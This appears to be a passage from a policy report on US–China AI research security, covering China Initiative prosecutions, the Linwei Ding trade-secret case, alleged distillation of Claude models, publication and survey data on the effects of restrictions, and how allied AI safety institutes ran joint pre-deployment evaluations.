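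A year earlier, in November 2020, the official figure was lower still. The Trump administration called academia "one of our most vulnerable sectors" but conceded that it had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, according to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*. Neither count covers the whole programme, which also dealt with corporate theft and hacking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* that some of the guilty verdicts were for clear economic espionage and technology theft, while others were for what looked like minor administrative infractions.

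The best-known failure was the case against Gang Chen, who directed a nanoengineering laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Federal agents arrested him in January 2021. A University of Virginia list of such cases gives the charge as grant fraud, for allegedly failing to disclose contracts, appointments and awards. According to The Wire China, within about a week a letter in his defence had close to 200 signatures, and MIT told its faculty that it would pay his legal costs.

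A year later prosecutors acknowledged that Chen had never been obliged to disclose those affiliations and dropped the charges, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. The law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* adds that the government admitted it could no longer meet its burden of proof. The case revealed nothing about leaks, but it showed that a scientist with Chinese ties could spend a year under indictment because investigators had misunderstood what a form required. An American who joins a testing project with Chinese partners would be wise to get the funder's disclosure rules in writing first.

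Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist and a leader in nanoscience, was convicted of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and leaving income from a Chinese university off his tax returns, according to CSET's summary. Few people would trust a colleague with private test questions after learning that he had hidden who was paying him. But the convictions don't establish that Lieber passed any technology to China. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, argued that putting cases like his under an espionage label "does more harm than good". The South China Morning Post's *Who are China-linked scientists under US investigation* reports that Lieber, after retiring from Harvard, confirmed that he was exploring opportunities in mainland China and elsewhere. If he took one in China, the country would gain his expertise openly.

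Other academics were prosecuted without a finding that they had leaked anything. Anming Hu, a nanotechnologist at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. Prosecutors accused him of lying to NASA about his affiliation with a Chinese university, and he was acquitted in September 2021. By then, his university had suspended him without pay and then fired him, though it later took him back, Chemistry World reports. The investigation of Franklin Tao, another professor, began with fabricated allegations of economic espionage and found no spying or theft of intellectual property, according to Just Security's *Amid New Trial, End of Chinese Espionage “Initiative” Brings Little Relief*. Prosecutors still charged him with lying to university administrators and failing to report a possible conflict of interest.

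Olsen ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. He said that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Universities had told him that the grant cases were frightening scientists. He also wanted a strategy that covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, and did not concede that they had been improper.

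His new rules for academic cases were more cautious. Lawyers in the department's National Security Division would supervise each case and ask whether the scientist had acted deliberately, whether the omission mattered, and whether it had any link to national or economic security. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission would be less likely to face criminal charges. Investigations of theft and spying continued as before.

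### The Google engineer

The clearest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. Over about a year, starting in May 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, while the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions only "more than two thousand pages" containing trade secrets. The larger figure presumably covers everything he copied.

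The secrets described the chips that Google designs for AI, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not list model weights or testing methods among them. A tester would rarely need to see this technology, which is for building large models.

While he was still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google identity card while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, so that he would seem to be at the office. Late that year he applied for a government-sponsored "talent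 plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes Chinese authorities use to attract skilled people. In December, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, decided on 20 August that the evidence didn't prove this and threw out all seven espionage convictions.

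The prosecution's main problem was timing. The signs that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023, but he had finished copying the files that April. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. At most, the evidence suggested that Ding had later developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

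The theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports disagree on the size of the fine. Mint and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.

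It is also uncertain whether the files reached anyone in China, so even the best documented AI case proves only that the secrets left Google. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but the verdict is consistent with the claim, because copying the secrets with the intention of using them was enough for theft.

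Ding took information using a company laptop and an employee's access to internal documents, and nobody stopped him for a year. He didn't need a research partnership. A foreign tester with the same equipment, access and time would pose the same risk, whatever the subject of the test. Stealing would be much harder for a tester who typed questions into a separate system and had no account on the company's network.

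Information has also leaked by this route outside AI. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company that worked on sensors for detecting missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

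Proving the Chinese state's part in such thefts is harder, even when the state owns the defendant. Pangang Group was the first company owned by the Chinese government to be charged under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors accused it of a scheme to steal DuPont's technology for making titanium products. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department dropped the case in the middle of the trial and cannot bring the charges again.

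### Answers as training data

A company can also learn from a rival's model without copying its files. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic said that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, an article on the trade website AI Productivity, gives more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The questions concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

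OpenAI accused DeepSeek of the same thing that month, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised that the government would help companies detect the practice and look for ways to punish it. The day before the memo, a committee of the House of Representatives had advanced a bill to publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

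China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare, which also reports that the United States sent Beijing a formal diplomatic complaint. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) quotes the embassy as also opposing "unjustified suppression". A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, with distillation as the justification.

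The detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused, and outsiders can't check them without its records. Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. Its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service. It is unclear how much the Chinese models gained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution cites a Stanford University report that the gap between the two countries' best models has "effectively closed", but good Chinese engineering could also explain that.

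This route is more relevant to joint testing than Ding's, because a tester also questions a model and keeps the answers. But joint tests are much smaller. If a Chinese partner asks an American model the 100 questions about false beliefs ten times each, it gets 1,000 answers. DeepSeek's alleged campaign, the smallest of the three, was 150 times that size. The number of answers understates how much an agent test reveals, since the log of a long coding task contains far more information than a sentence about arthritis. Even so, the model's owner can limit the number of queries in a joint test and record every one. Someone who can open thousands of false accounts has little reason to use a testing agreement to collect answers, unless the model is unreleased.

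### Hacking, recruitment and the empty row

Hackers have taken information on a larger scale than any single employee, but the public cases are less specific about AI. Olsen said that in 2021 the Chinese government had used flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a widely used email system, against thousands of victims worldwide. He didn't say that the hackers were after AI models. In a joint test, shared computers or accounts could give such hackers another way in.

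Recruitment is harder to define because much of it is legal. ASBMB reports that the Trump administration warned of the high pay, titles and custom-built laboratories that talent programmes offer, but accepted that joining one isn't necessarily a crime. A tester may reasonably ask partners about such payments without treating every payment as a sign of spying.

In November 2026, the New York Times reported allegations that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a businesswoman to gather intelligence on Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mathur in *Why Nvidia's board is investigating CEO Jensen Huang*. She had worked for a data centre company that was a large Nvidia customer. The ministry's alleged aims may also have included influencing Nvidia's position on selling advanced chips to China.

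Nvidia's board opened an inquiry and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security were compromised. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Huang resigned days after the inquiry began. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* reports that the company gave no specific reason and that no public evidence shows he knowingly took part in an intelligence operation. If the allegations are true, the approach came through business and a personal relationship, not through joint research.

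| Route | Case | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Insider theft | Linwei Ding at Google; Chenguang Gong at a maker of missile sensors | Theft in both cases. In Ding's, the court found no adequate proof of intent to benefit the Chinese government |
| Hacking | Microsoft Exchange campaign, 2021 | The US government blames China's; no theft of AI models shown |
| Model outputs | Alleged distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Accusations by companies and US officials, which China denies |
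| Recruitment | Charles Lieber's concealed ties to China | False statements and unreported income; no transfer of technology shown |
| Open academic partnership | None found among these cases | Charges against academics mostly concerned disclosure |

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that enforcement has been busiest against the smuggling of goods. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China. Joint testing adds little to the risk of smuggling as long as each side uses its own computers.

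### Leaks that never reach a court

Court cases are a biased sample of leaks, so the last row of the table is only mildly reassuring. Investigators never discover some thefts, and governments may keep others secret, for instance to protect an informant. Prosecutors also choose where to look. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A programme named after China would be expected to produce cases about China, so the number of cases is a poor measure of how China compares with other countries.

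Estimating the risk of a joint project also requires knowing how many such projects took place without a leak, and nobody keeps that count. Suppose there were 1,000 joint projects, 1% of them leaked a secret, and investigators caught one leak in ten. Investigators would find one case on average, and there would be about a 35% chance that they found none, even though ten projects had leaked. If 10% of the projects leaked, they would expect to find ten cases and would be very unlikely to find none. Finding no cases is therefore decent evidence against frequent leaks but weak evidence against occasional ones. If investigators caught only one leak in 100, it would be weak evidence against both.

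Security services worry about leaks that are especially hard to detect. In 2018 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, warned a Senate committee about "non-traditional collectors, especially in the academic setting", as Eddington, an analyst at the Cato Institute, recounts. Wray meant people such as students and scientists who gather information without being professional spies. On this view, the absence of cases is weak reassurance, because investigators will find no copied file if a visiting researcher just remembers what they learned, such as the lessons about running a laboratory that Hecker described.

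That argument has force, but on its own it would justify suspicion of any partnership, whatever investigators found. Under the China Initiative, investigators spent more than three years examining academics' grants, emails and foreign ties. They had a strong incentive to find stolen technology, yet several of their most prominent cases concerned disclosure forms and collapsed. Their failure is stronger evidence against theft than a lack of cases would be if nobody had looked. But it applies mainly to research that both sides meant to publish, where there was little to steal. A project that shared private attack tasks or an unreleased model would give a partner much more to take, and prosecutions of professors over their grant applications are a poor guide to how often a partner would take it.

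## What publication data and surveys show about restrictions

Investigators spent years examining American academics with Chinese ties and found little stolen technology. Their investigations led some scientists to drop their Chinese partners, change subjects or leave the country. Publication records and surveys can show roughly how many did so and what happened to their research. These data measure the harm from restrictions but not the security gained, because they don't include thefts that were prevented.

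### Papers written together

Before the pandemic, American and Chinese scientists had the largest research partnership in the world, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). About a quarter of American science and engineering papers have at least one author in China, according to US government figures cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023) describes how the two countries' research drew together over several decades and then began to separate.

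The downturn in US–China collaboration is easiest to date in the life sciences, where China has been the main foreign partner of American researchers since 2013. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that growth in the share of American papers with a Chinese partner slowed in 2019, and that the share then fell until 2021, when the data end.

The number of joint papers can fall more than the amount of joint work. Databases usually count a paper as joint if it lists addresses in both countries, so a professor with posts in Boston and Beijing can write one alone. *Changes in co-publication patterns* reports fewer authors with addresses in both countries and treats this as direct evidence of political tension. Some authors presumably gave up their Chinese posts, but others may have just stopped listing the second address.

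Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans. China has ranked first since then, though the series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years are incomplete. It therefore stayed first through most or all of the China Initiative. This is mildly encouraging for joint testing, but the number of joint papers could have fallen while China stayed first, and most American AI safety papers have no foreign author.

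China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in a 2026 essay contest, claims that joint research on AI governance has intensified since Donald Trump returned to office. Its evidence is meetings, joint statements and a shared glossary, which show that researchers still talk to each other but not that they are writing more papers together.

### The health investigations

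In August 2018 the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, wrote to universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the known investigations covered 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases involved money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

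Jia and colleagues studied how this affected everyone else. They compared 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had partners in other foreign countries but none in China. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021 and treated 2019 as the first affected year, since research takes time to reach print.

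Their main measure was the number of citations to the papers that a scientist published in a given year. The averages were:

| Group | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Later figure as a share of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had Chinese partners | 383.8 | 147.4 | 38.4% |
| Had only other foreign partners | 114.0 | 47.9 | 42.0% |

Average citations fell steeply in both groups, but this means little by itself because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The comparison group, which had no Chinese ties, kept 42.0% of its earlier average. If the scientists with Chinese partners had done the same, they would have averaged about 161 citations, but they averaged 147, roughly 9% fewer.

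Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the investigations. That is a fairly strong assumption here, because the scientists with Chinese partners published about twice as many papers as the others. Jia and colleagues checked the years before 2019 and found no sign that the groups were already diverging.

Their full estimate also adjusts for each scientist's earlier output and for whether the scientist was Asian, which they inferred from surnames. It gives a drop of 10.5% with a standard error of 0.8 points, so the 95% range is about 9% to 12%. The choice of method adds uncertainty beyond that range. The drop is 18% without the adjustments, and 8.2% when the model uses raw counts instead of logarithms.

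Scientists with Chinese partners published nearly as many papers as before, but other scientists cited their work less. The number of papers fell by about 2% in PubMed, the main medical database, and by about 1% overall. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the work got worse or whether other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

The drop was no larger at universities where the press had reported investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that scientists reacted to the general news and not only to investigations at their own universities. They also did not make up for lost Chinese collaborations by working with partners in other countries. In interviews with 12 mostly senior scientists, several said that they relied on equipment in China or recruited students through their partners there. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of these had nearly closed the laboratory.

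Some of these biologists needed a machine in Shanghai, but AI testers don't depend on equipment there in the same way. Losing a Chinese partner might therefore disrupt a testing project less, at least if the project mainly needs question sets and a model that anyone can download. But several interviewees had a worry that applies to any field. They could legally keep their Chinese partners while taking US government money, but they feared the consequences of a mistake on a form, so they felt they had to choose between the two.

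### Students and scientists with Chinese names

Flynn and colleagues studied the wider effect of tension between the US and China. They treated 2016 as the start, when hostile talk about China increased during the US presidential campaign, and their data end in 2019. For most comparisons, they used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese, then compared those people with others in the same fields. They used online CVs for students and publication records for researchers.

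| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student enrols in the United States | Ethnically Chinese students and other students | −3.5 percentage points, from an average of 24% | 0.8 |
| Graduate of a US university takes a first job there | Ethnically Chinese graduates and other graduates | −3.6 percentage points, from an average of 85% | 0.9 |
| Papers per year, researchers in the United States | Ethnically Chinese researchers and matched others | −8% | 0.9 |
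| Risk of stopping publication, researchers in the United States | The same groups | +10% | 1.1 |
| Share of references in Chinese papers | References to US papers and to UK papers | −1.4 percentage points | 0.4 |
| Papers per year, researchers in China | Those who relied on US research and those who relied on UK research | −2% | 1.6 |

The harm shown in this table falls mostly on the United States. Researchers in China cited American work less, especially recent and important work, but their output hardly suffered. On average, American teams cited Chinese papers as much as before.

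Flynn and colleagues estimate that at least 5,760 Chinese students who would have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. They also estimate that ethnically Chinese researchers would have published another 92,197 papers. They acknowledge that the second number is probably too high because they treated every paper as having one author.

These estimates are less settled than their small standard errors suggest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its estimate of the productivity loss has risen from up to 6% in the original version, according to Fortune (2024), to between 8% and 11% in the May 2025 revision, depending on the measure.

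The timing is also odd, because tension could hardly have had much effect in 2016. Students who started a doctorate that autumn would usually have applied the winter before, and papers that came out that year were largely finished by then. The gaps kept widening until 2019, which fits the explanation better.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that a hostile atmosphere contributed more to the fall in research output than formal rules did. They found that output fell about as much among ethnically Chinese researchers with no ties to China as among those with ties. It also fell by about 5% among people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom presumably grew up in America. If they are right, relaxing a rule about Chinese partners would not fully undo the damage. But output would probably also have fallen about equally among people with and without ties if the cause had little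 to do with China policy.

One of Jia and colleagues' results seems to conflict with this conclusion. Among life scientists without Chinese partners, citations to Asian scientists' work rose by about 9% after 2018, relative to citations to their non-Asian colleagues' work. This isn't a direct contradiction, because the two studies differ in their fields, years and measures, and "Asian" is a much broader group than "Chinese". Still, the result is a reason to trust the evidence about people with Chinese partners more than the evidence about everyone with a Chinese name.

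### Grants and departures

The preprint *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines funding in science and engineering more broadly. It compares 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all outside China. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than the second. The p-value of 0.001 implies a 95% range of very roughly 8% to 26%. Total funding fell by 10.8%, but this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

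By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95% of those without. The two groups had not differed before 2019. Those who stopped publishing were concentrated in fields that include engineering and computing, so this evidence is more relevant to AI than the medical evidence.

Many of those who stayed changed subjects. Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose prosecution failed, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who switched generally lost less funding than those who didn't, but in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, they lost more. Funders in those fields may have cared more about a scientist's record than the new topic, or scientists may have switched because their funding was already running out.

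Some of these scientists may have stopped applying for grants, so lower funding doesn't prove that agencies turned them down. Xie, Lin and colleagues report in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) that applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17% overall and by 28% among Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020. But most of that decade came before the China Initiative, so the initiative can explain only part of the difference.

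### What scientists of Chinese descent reported

Xie and colleagues also ran an online survey between December 2021 and March 2022, which 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities answered. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research, and 65% worried about collaborating with China. While 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

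Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45% wished to avoid applying for them. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid applying, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion. Engineering and computer science faculty were more likely than others to want to avoid federal grants, but this difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for fear.

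The sampling error on the 72% is only about 1.2 percentage points, but that doesn't account for bias from respondents choosing to take part. If scientists who felt unsafe were twice as likely to answer as those who didn't, their true share would be about 56%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 46%. Even these figures are high, but nobody knows the real ratio of response rates.

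Xie and colleagues warn that self-selection and respondents' wish to give the expected answers probably exaggerated the harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that scientists founded in response to Chen's arrest. Two of them chaired the forum's research committee, according to its *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023). While the survey was open, prosecutors dropped Chen's case and the government ended the China Initiative, so the subject was in the news.

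A 2021 survey by Lee and Li, which Flynn and colleagues cite, has the advantage of a comparison group. About 51% of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 12% of non-Chinese scientists. Self-selection could exaggerate this gap too, but it could explain the whole gap only if it worked very differently in the two groups.

Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief on the published version of the Xie study, reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States left in 2010 and 2,621 left in 2021. Two thirds of the later group went to China. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the number who have returned to China is very small relative to all Chinese-American scientists and engineers.

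The survey is more than four years old, and attitudes may have improved or worsened since. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, as recognising that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers. She promised to repair relations with them. But Flynn and colleagues note that the second Trump administration has revoked some Chinese students' visas, which is unlikely to reassure young AI researchers deciding where to study.

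### Other explanations

The pandemic can't explain what Flynn and colleagues found, since their data stop in 2019. It is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap that Jia and colleagues found. Everyone in their study had foreign partners, but China's pandemic policies may have hit those with Chinese partners hardest. The gap already appears in 2019, and leaving out papers about COVID doesn't change the result. However, a paper from 2019 collects most of its citations later, so even the 2019 figures aren't entirely free of the pandemic's effects.

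They also found larger drops in fields that depend more on NIH money, which suggests the investigations contributed. Drops were also larger in fields with more US-China collaboration, but disrupted travel to China would produce the same pattern. The pandemic could plausibly explain some of the effect in both the Jia and Li studies.

Visa rules explain little of the early fall in student numbers. The United States tightened visas for Chinese students in some sensitive fields in 2018, two years after enrolment began to drop, and refusal rates for Chinese students did not jump in 2016. Flynn and colleagues also obtained application figures from two universities. Chinese applications, which students submit before any visa decision, fell by about a third at the university in a Republican-leaning state but did not fall at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. However, two universities are a very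 small sample, and they may differ in ways unrelated to politics.

China has tried for years to bring its scientists home, through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program. Flynn and colleagues did not find the increase in ethnically Chinese students enrolling at Chinese universities that would be expected if better offers at home were keeping them away from America. These students instead became 2.2 percentage points more likely to enrol in other English-speaking countries. In March 2020, China stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals, which may have made them less keen on joint papers. This change came too late to affect Flynn and colleagues' results, but it falls within the years that Jia and colleagues studied.

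The growth of Chinese research is harder to rule out as a cause of departures. The preprint by Xie and colleagues shows that by 2018 junior scientists were already returning to China at four to five times the rate of 2005–2010, and by 2021 at five to six times that rate in most fields. Most of the rise therefore came before the China Initiative could have had much effect. Stanford SCCEI reports that departures rose by 75% after the initiative began, but without a comparison group this figure doesn't separate scientists who felt pushed out from those who left for a better job.

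The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu announced in 2019 that he would leave the University of California, Los Angeles, for China, where he went on to lead an AI institute at Peking University. An article that circulated widely on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him back. A large budget and a prestigious post may have influenced his decision just as much.

The growth of research within China is a weaker explanation for the falls in citations and grants, because the studies that found those falls compare scientists who all worked in the United States. There is fairly good evidence that restrictions and the fear around them harmed scientists with Chinese partners. A loss of around 10% in citations seems plausible for the life sciences, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI testing.

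### Cost without a measure of security

In publication data, every missing paper counts as a loss. If a restriction stopped an American engineer from helping to improve a Chinese missile, the unwritten paper would count against the restriction in the same way as an abandoned cancer study. Flynn and colleagues say that policymakers must balance the measured losses against national security, but their study doesn't attempt to measure the effects on security.

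Jia and colleagues found harm across most institutions and many fields, including ones with no obvious link to national security, where it is hard to see what the country gained. Li and colleagues found that exits were concentrated in fields that officials consider sensitive. A supporter of restrictions could say that those are the fields where restrictions should have an effect. Whether the exits made anyone safer depends on what those scientists would have shared with China, and publication records can't show that.

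The limited evidence on whether restrictions slowed Chinese science in general is mixed. Flynn and colleagues found no clear loss of output by 2019 among Chinese researchers who had relied on American work. Jia and colleagues found that by 2021 Chinese and American output had both grown more slowly in the fields where American scientists with Chinese partners lost the most citations. This is only a correlation across fields, and slowing a rival's medical research is a doubtful way to improve security.

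For AI testing, how widely the fear spreads matters more than any single percentage. Even if a government restricts only elicitation methods and private attack tasks, scientists might avoid writing a harmless question set with a colleague in Beijing. A legal exemption won't help someone who is afraid of filling in the disclosure form wrongly. Funders could address that fear cheaply by approving the partner and the paperwork in writing before a project starts, without requiring anyone to share more sensitive material.

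## AI tests run by allies together and by the United States and China apart

How much is lost because of that fear depends on what joint testing would have produced. The best evidence comes from friendly governments, whose institutes have tested AI models together since 2024. They faced few of the security worries that an American-Chinese project would raise, but they still had trouble agreeing on how well one model did grade-school maths.

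### The American and British test of o1

Before OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024, it gave the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and UK AISI a limited period of access. Staff at both institutes tested o1's abilities in hacking, biological research, and software and AI development. They shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, according to the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

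In the joint test, each institute ran its own tasks and wrote up its own results, and the two helped each other with method and interpretation. This was close to parallel testing, except that both tested the same unreleased model. Although the two countries are close allies, the British institute didn't publish any of its biology results.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) took several rounds of testing to get a fair score. Staff first ran a small set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full tests, then fixed the faults they found and ran everything again. The early version of o1 had trouble calling its tools, for example, so the testers added simple ways for it to recover from errors. A partner who skipped this work would have got scores that partly reflected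 the faults, but joining in would have shown them how the testers draw out a model's full abilities, which is what rivals least want to share.

The two hacking tests show how differently two institutes can measure the same danger:

| | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 public competition challenges, called Cybench | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| How it rated difficulty | Time the first human team needed | Experts' view of the skill an attacker would need |
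| o1's score | 45% | 79% on tasks for technical non-experts, 36% on apprentice tasks |
| Best comparison model | 35% | 90% and 46% |

o1 scored highest of the five models in the American hacking test but trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the British one. Neither ranking is firm, because the American scores have standard errors of about eight points and the British gaps were also within the margin of error. The choice of tasks probably affects the rankings too. All three challenges that only o1 solved in the American test were about cryptography, so a set with fewer cryptography challenges would have given it a smaller lead.

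Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. This rule is generous, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. On a single attempt, o1 solved 34.5% of the American tasks on average. If one institute had reported single attempts and the other the best of ten, their scores for the same model on the same tasks could have differed by ten percentage points.

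The technical report first gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46% and later as 36%, and the summary uses 36%. There were 13 of these tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 13 comes to 36% (five would be 38%). The report also gives 36% for apprentice tasks in finding software flaws, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. A rival government that found even this small mistake would have to decide whether it was an accident.

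Only two of the British tasks were at expert level, and none required the skill of a national hacking team. Both institutes warned that their results didn't show whether o1 was safe to release.

A Chinese partner would have found the American half of the testing especially hard to join. Experts from the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, reviewed records of o1's hacking attempts, and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. A joint American-Chinese test would presumably have to do without such experts, and some of their expertise would be hard to replace.

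### Three institutes and one maths test

A smaller exercise in October and November 2024 is better evidence that joint testing can be worthwhile. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, for the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They wanted to learn how to work together, so they chose public tests on which many models already scored well. Their experts met every week and recorded the settings they used.

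All three tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after giving it eight worked examples and letting it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 89.9%, more than six points below the American one.

The teams exchanged code and output logs and went through the model's answers together. They found that the programs they used to pick out the final answer differed, and so did their limits on the length of a reply. A reply that hits the limit can stop before it reaches the answer, and a program that expects "42" may reject "42 apples". After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results (± figures where the institutes supplied them):

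| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The testers compared procedures and found a fault, which is what a supporter of joint testing would hope to see. But this fault was easy to find, because GSM8K is a famous test and Singapore might have noticed a low score by comparing it with published figures. A second tester is more useful for a private test, which has no published scores to compare.

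SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall R (how much of the right answer it gives). The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one, though neither team had made a mistake. The Americans had spent extra time improving their prompts, with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, while the British had given basic instructions. As with the chatbot and the 100 questions, each score shows how the model performs for a different kind of user. The network reported the range of results across methods, which is more honest than choosing one score.

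If an institute in Shanghai had published the 73 and one in Washington the 83, each would have had some reason to suspect the other of skewing its result. The three allies could resolve the disagreement because they showed each other their prompts, code and logs. Sharing these is safe when the test uses maths problems. In a test of hacking or bioweapons, the logs may contain working instructions, so the material that would explain a disagreement is also the most dangerous to share.

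### Mandarin without a Chinese partner

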